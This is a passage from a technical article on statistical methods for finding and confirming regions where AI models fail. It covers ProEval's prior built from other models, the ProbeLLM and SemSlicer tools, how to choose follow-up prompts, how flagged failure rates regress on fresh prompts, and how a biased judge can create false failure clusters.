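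Precision at 10 only partly measures resolution. A method that finds ten examples from a planted group of 500 can score 100% even if it misses the other 490 or misplaces the group's boundary. The evaluation by Eyuboglu and colleagues also scores whichever discovered group best matches the planted one. A developer with a real model doesn't know which discovered groups to trust and would need to check them by hand or on new data.

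These results come from classifiers, most of them for images, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. Zeng and colleagues' test of EvalTree with simulated weaknesses is more relevant because it used language-model benchmarks, but it doesn't show how small a weakness a particular set of prompts could reveal.

Every case in Eyuboglu and colleagues' collection contains a weak group, so testing a method on it can't reveal how often the method reports a weakness when there is none. This matters for a method that always returns a group. In the invented test set, a search for the worst 5% of prompts could pick 50 of the 100 failures if it gave little weight to the links between prompts. That group would have a 100% failure rate even if the model's true failure rate was 10% everywhere.

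## Testing further and confirming a flagged region

A flagged region may be a false alarm, so a tester has to check it on new prompts. New prompts can also fill gaps in coverage or uncover failures that the first test set missed. A tester who can afford only 100 new prompts has to choose among these uses, because each requires prompts from a different part of the task space.

### Four aims for new prompts

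The table shows where the next prompt would go in the invented test set under each of four aims. It uses shrinkage towards 10% with m = 20, and the last row assumes that real use has the same mix of topics as the test set.

| Aim | Pick the topic where | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty everywhere | one more prompt most reduces the variance of the topic's rate | Laboratory safety | Coding |
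| Find more failures | the estimated failure rate is highest | Laboratory safety | Summarising |
| Sort topics into above and below 10% | the 95% interval extends furthest past 10% on the other side from the estimate | Swahili dialogue | Medical advice |
| Estimate the overall rate | one more prompt most reduces the variance of the overall rate | Medical advice | Swahili dialogue |

For a topic with n prompts and an estimated failure rate p, one more prompt reduces the variance by an average of

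p(1 − p) / (n + m + 1)².

This reduction is nearly 300 times as large for laboratory safety as for coding. When the goal is to estimate the overall rate, the tester multiplies the reduction by the square of the topic's share of use. Laboratory safety makes up only 1.5% of the prompts, so learning more about it barely improves the overall estimate, and medical advice ranks first.

The first two aims soon lead to different choices. If the model succeeded on all of the next ten laboratory prompts, a tester looking for failures would move on to tax law, while one trying to reduce uncertainty would move on to Swahili dialogue.

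ACE's rules for choosing capabilities serve the first aim. The best method also depends on the budget, since the one that ranked Saban's failure clusters best with 10 tasks wasn't the best with 500.

### Tracing the edge of a failing region

Level-set estimation means finding where an unknown quantity is above or below a threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) studies how to choose measurements for this when each one takes substantial resources. On a failure map, the quantity is the failure rate, and the useful prompts are those near the edge of the failing region.

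The number of prompts needed to locate the edge of a flagged region depends mostly on how sharply the failure rate changes there. Suppose that a model's failure rate jumps from 10% to 40% at some contract length between 1,000 and 33,000 words. The tester tries 20 contracts of the middle length and treats the rate as high if at least five fail. This gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time. Each test halves the range, so five tests take 100 prompts and narrow it to 1,000 words. The chance that all five results are right is a bit under 80%.

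If the rate instead rises gradually with length and the threshold is 25%, the tester may have to distinguish a rate of 25% from one of 30%. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, that takes about 480 prompts at a single length. Reporting a range of lengths where the rate may cross the threshold would be better than drawing a precise line.

Outcomes of 0 and 1 also complicate the choice of prompts. Many methods calculate how the map would change after one more measurement, but the formulas for continuous measurements don't work for these outcomes. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham et al., 2022) derives formulas for yes-or-no responses, which are common in experiments on human perception. Results from these studies may not apply to prompts in an embedding. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level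 Set Estimation* (2018), for example, compares selection rules on artificial problems with one to six dimensions.

### A prior learned from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses one statistical model, a Gaussian process, both to estimate the overall failure rate and to search for failures. The model's starting assumptions come from the results of other AI models.

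If N other models have answered the same questions, with yᵢⱼ equal to 1 when model i failed on question j, ProEval starts from

mean(j) = Σᵢ yᵢⱼ / N

covariance(j, k) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − mean(j))(yᵢₖ − mean(k)) / (N − 1).

The mean is how often the other models failed on a question. The covariance between two questions is positive if models that failed on one tended to fail on the other. When the new model fails on question j, ProEval therefore raises its predicted chance of failure on questions that the same models tended to fail, without using text similarity.

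This prior can miss failures peculiar to the new model. If every other model answered a question correctly, the prior gives that question a mean of 0 and a covariance of 0 with every question. ProEval then predicts success with complete certainty, however the new model performs on other questions, so there is no reason to test it on that one.

When nobody has results for the questions, ProEval uses text embeddings instead, either as they are or adjusted to fit earlier results on other benchmarks.

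To estimate the overall rate, ProEval picks the question that would most reduce the variance of its estimate. The outcomes don't affect that variance, so the tester can choose a whole batch of questions in advance. ProEval then averages its predictions over all the questions, including those the model never answered.

To find failures, it scores each question x by

variance at x, if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise,

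where μ(x) is the predicted failure score, σ(x) is its standard deviation and λ is the threshold. It tests the question with the highest score, which is the most uncertain of those that qualify.

With a positive β, questions qualify if they could plausibly be above the threshold, even if they probably aren't. With β = 1.96 and λ = 15%, the rule would include Swahili dialogue, one of the invented topics, because the upper limit is 15.4% even though the model never failed in ten prompts. Including it makes sense in a search, since Swahili dialogue needs more testing. But a map that coloured all the qualifying topics red would show it as a weakness. To locate weaknesses, the tester should use the lower limit, μ − βσ, which isn't above 15% for any of the eight topics.

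### What ProEval's savings depend on

Huang and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a failure rate within one percentage point. They compared the methods on four benchmarks with one tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ProEval often needed only one or two answers. Each count is the smallest number of samples at which the error falls to one point, but a tester who doesn't know the true failure rate can't tell when the error has fallen that far.

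One or two answers can be enough only because the prior contains most of the information. The paper also gives errors on nine benchmarks when the tester can check just 1% of the questions. The table averages these errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Source of the prior | How the questions were chosen | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain average of the answers | At random | 6.7 |
| Other models' results on the same questions | At random | 2.7 |
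| Other models' results on the same questions | By ProEval | 1.5 |
| The same, for a model with no earlier results | By ProEval | 1.9 |
| Text embedding | By ProEval | 10.6 |
| Adjusted text embedding | By ProEval | 7.3 |
| Text embedding, for a new model and a new benchmark | By ProEval | 7.1 |

About four-fifths of the improvement from 6.7 to 1.5 points comes from the prior, and the rest from choosing the questions well. With text embeddings, ProEval does no better on average than a plain random sample. Huang and colleagues point out that in the last row it beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its losses on the other three outweigh those gains.

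A tester who has just flagged a region will test it further with newly written prompts. No other model has answered these prompts, so the large savings don't apply unless the tester pays to run other models on them too.

The other models also have to resemble the tested one. Choosing them badly raised the error by up to 100 times in one comparison. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the tested model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate.

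Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and put a limit on its error. The proof assumes that all the models' scores come from one shared distribution, and the limit is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. A developer with hundreds of versions of one model might meet that second condition, but the paper's experiments used only 16 models, so the evidence for the method is the errors measured in those experiments.

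Combining each question's embedding with an embedding of the model's written reasoning reduced the error on six of seven benchmarks. But the model presumably has to answer every question first, so this would save only the work of judging the answers.

### Searching for failures

In the search experiments, ProEval used text embeddings to look for failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It either picked questions from an existing pool or gave its picks to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, as examples for writing harder questions. The table shows the share of 100 tries that failed, averaged over ten runs.

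| How the questions were obtained | General reasoning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| From the pool at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| From the pool by ProEval's rule | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Newly written without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Newly written from random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Newly written from ProEval's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| The same, with an assigned topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

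Embeddings that gave poor estimates of the overall failure rate were still useful for finding failures, because a search needs only a rough ranking of questions by how likely the model is to fail them, not an accurate failure rate.

The last method assigns topics to stop the writer from producing variations of one problem. It chooses them with a rule that balances topics that have produced many failures against topics that have rarely been tried. On general reasoning questions, the method found fewer but more varied failures than unguided writing did.

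These percentages show how productive each search was. They don't estimate how often users would see a failure, because the search targeted hard questions.

Newly written questions can also have wrong answer keys. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of them by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered eight incorrectly. On five of those, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the test recorded a success. On another, Flash gave the right answer with faulty reasoning, so the test recorded a failure. They conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds. Eight questions are too few to support that conclusion, but the check shows how a judge that shares the tested model's mistakes can hide them.

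*ProbeLLM* searches with a tree of questions. Starting from known failures, it either writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered or makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name. To decide which question v to build on, it adds a bonus for questions it has rarely used:

score = failure rate of v's offspring + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has built on v, and N is the same count for v's parent. With β = 0.5 and N = 55, a question with 20% failures in 5 tries scores 0.65, and one with 40% in 50 tries scores 0.54. ProbeLLM would therefore try the less explored question first.

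With 100 tries per benchmark, the search generated questions from four benchmarks on which GPT-5.2 had error rates of 21% to 41%. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If that share applies to these questions, wrong reference answers could cause about six failures per 100, a substantial part of GPT-5.2's total.

ProbeLLM then clusters the failures by a description of what went wrong. To describe each cluster, it gives a language model the cluster's most typical failures, failures near its edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs can suggest what separates failure from success, but they can't confirm the description because the search chose them by their outcomes.

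The paper's theoretical argument has the same limit. In it, a weakness counts as confirmed once the model fails at least one variation of a question it has already failed. If the background failure rate is 10%, ten independent prompts from anywhere in the task space would include at least one failure, and so meet this criterion, 65% of the time.

### Keeping some prompts random

A search guided by earlier results runs few tests where the model is predicted to succeed, so it may never reveal that those predictions are wrong. The failures it finds also can't simply be included in the average, because they would bias it in the same way that prompts placed where testers expected failures bias a map.

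Weights can correct the average if the selection involves some randomness. If real use produces prompt x with probability u(x), and the search picks it with probability q(x), each outcome gets the weight u(x)/q(x). Prompts that the search picks more often than they occur in real use then count for less. If q(x) is zero, weighting can't correct for the missing result. Drawing a fifth of the prompts at random from real use ensures that q(x) is at least 0.2 × u(x), so no weight exceeds 5.

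Reporting the random prompts separately is simpler. They also provide a fair test of the map, because the tester can compare its predictions with the actual results. But 20 random prompts are a weak check on rare failures. If all 20 succeed, the overall failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 13.9%, and ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 successes without a failure.

### Confirming a region on fresh prompts

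Suppose that a scan has flagged the group of 20 dose calculations, 12 of which failed. To confirm the weakness, the tester should

1. describe the region in words that someone could apply without seeing the failures, such as "asks for a medicine dose based on the patient's weight"
2. have someone who hasn't seen the failed prompts write new ones from the description, using many different templates
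3. write matching prompts just outside the region, with similar length, format and difficulty
4. fix the number of prompts, the scoring rule, the statistical test and the smallest difference that matters
5. run the test once and report the result, whatever it is.

The matching prompts help identify the cause. One set could ask about the same medicines without a calculation, and another could use the same arithmetic to work out quantities of paint. If the model fails on paint as often as on doses, the weakness is in arithmetic and the description is too narrow. If it fails only on doses, the result supports the original description.

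Comparing two groups takes more prompts than comparing one group with a known rate. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, distinguishing a 30% failure rate from 10% takes about 49 prompts in each group, compared with the earlier figure of 19 for a known background rate. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 157 in each group, compared with 69.

The new test needs to correct only for the number of regions it checks, not the number of windows the original scan searched. Checking three regions with the Bonferroni correction raises the number of prompts needed from 157 to about 224.

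A confirmation test with too few prompts can easily miss a real weakness, so failing to find one doesn't always refute it. The tester should report the difference between the two groups with its uncertainty interval. If the interval includes differences large enough to matter, the test hasn't ruled out a weakness.

### Why the rate usually falls

A flagged region's failure rate will probably be lower on fresh prompts, even if the weakness is real. The tester chose the region because its observed rate was high, but chance may have raised that rate, and it is unlikely to raise the rate as much on the new prompts.

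In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts divided at random into 50 groups of 20, the true failure rate is 10% in every group. The worst group's observed rate averages 27%, but its rate on fresh prompts averages 10%.

If some regions really are worse than others, a flagged region's failure rate on new prompts should fall only part of the way to the overall rate, and the shrunken estimate predicts how far. Laboratory safety failed on 33% of its prompts, and with m = 20 its expected rate on new prompts is 20%. Medical advice has more prompts, so the expected drop is smaller, from 18% to 16.7%.

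The result of a retest will vary. For 50 new laboratory prompts, the predicted rate of 20% has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, which includes the uncertainty in the true rate, so an observed rate of 12% would not be surprising. A developer who changed the model between the two tests could easily mistake that drop for an improvement. To measure the effect of a change, the developer should run both versions on the same fresh prompts.

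For the same reason, the tester shouldn't simply add the old results to the new ones. If 10 of the 50 new laboratory prompts failed, the new rate would be 20%, but adding the original 5 failures in 15 prompts would raise it to 23%.

### How often people's explanations hold up

Describing a group of failures also introduces error. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such descriptions are right. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs and recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning.

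Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly. There were 60 groups, and three students saw each one. A third of the groups came from Domino, a third came from PlaneSpot, and a third were random samples of the model's errors.

To check the resulting 180 descriptions, the researchers looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each one. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the descriptions.

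| Source of the group | Share of descriptions that held up | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 |
| All | 51% | 4.3 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The search methods probably help, but about half of all the descriptions were wrong by this standard.

With 15 photographs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 12 points, so chance could move a description across the 20-point line in either direction. The photographs also came from the collection that the algorithms had searched. They could include some of the original errors, which would make the descriptions look better than they were.

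A description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be right. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were right, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those two methods. The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of these groups, and all three gave different ones for 30%. It may therefore help to collect several descriptions of a flagged region and test each one.

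### When the cluster misrepresents the concept

Even when every prompt in a group fits the group's description, the group's failure rate can overstate the rate for all prompts that fit it, because the search selected for failures. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts that mention a date. A search for failures might group those 10 together and leave out the other 90. The group's failure rate would then be 100%, although the rate for all prompts that mention a date is only 10%.

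*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about automatic searches and proposes collecting every example that fits the description. Its tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "related to Muslims" into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for each text in a data set. This method can find comments about Saudi Arabia or Turkey that a search for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss.

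In the dose example, suppose the tester shortens the description to "asks about a medicine dose", and it now also fits 25 of the other 80 medical prompts, of which the model failed two. The failure rate for all the prompts that fit is then 14/45, or 31%, compared with 60% in the original group. This check takes little work because the model has already answered these prompts. The tester still needs fresh prompts, because the 45 include the failures that led to the description.

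Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. On seven of them, the model being tested was significantly less accurate than average. The best fully automatic version of SemSlicer found all seven and wrongly flagged one other. It did so with an average F1 score of only 71.6% (F1 combines the share of its matches that were right with the share of true members it found). The automatic versions cost $1.70 or less per group to sort 6,000 comments, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

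Wrong matches usually make a weakness look smaller. If only 70% of the matched prompts belong to a group with a 30% failure rate, and the rest fail at the background rate of 10%, the observed failure rate is 24%.

Some apparent mismatches come from errors in the human labels. Yang and colleagues examined 40 texts that SemSlicer had included but the annotators' labels excluded, and judged that 24 did belong. The description may also need revising. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, found that many merely contained words like "he" or "she", and realised they were really interested in imbalances of power. A tester should make such revisions before the final test, using prompts that won't be part of it.

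### False clusters made by the judge

Fresh prompts don't protect against a judge that makes more mistakes in one region than in another. If the true failure rate is p, the judge catches a share s of the failures and wrongly marks a share f of the successes as failures, the observed rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose two regions both have a true failure rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of failures in each. It wrongly marks 3% of successes as failures in the first region and 15% in the second, perhaps because the answers there are in a language it reads poorly.

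| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Real failures caught, as a share of all prompts | 9% | 9% |
| False alarms, as a share of all prompts | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Observed failure rate | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Share of recorded failures that are false | 23% | 60% |

The second region appears to have almost twice the failure rate of the first, although the model is equally reliable in both. With 100 prompts per region, the gap is about two standard errors. Adding prompts would only make this false difference look more certain, and retesting with the same judge would reproduce it.

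If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

The error rates have to come from the region itself. If the tester used the average false-alarm rate of 9% for both regions, the corrected rates would be 3.3% and 16.7%, and the false cluster would look even stronger.

To check the labels, the tester should draw random samples of recorded failures and recorded successes, inside the region and among the matching prompts outside it. People who know the subject should grade the answers without knowing the judge's decision or which region each prompt came from. Checking only recorded failures would miss any failures the judge marked as successes, and without the outside prompts the tester couldn't tell whether the judge is equally harsh there.

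For each region, the corrected rate is

observed rate × share of recorded failures that are real + (1 − observed rate) × share of recorded successes that are really failures.

In the second region, 40% of the recorded failures are real, and 1.3% of the recorded successes are actually failures. The corrected failure rate is 0.225 × 40% + 0.775 × 1.3%, or 10%. Checking 40 answers of each kind would give this estimate a standard error of about 2.2 points, in addition to the uncertainty in the observed rate. A sample of 40 recorded successes has a 59% chance of containing no missed failures, so finding none doesn't prove that the judge catches every failure.
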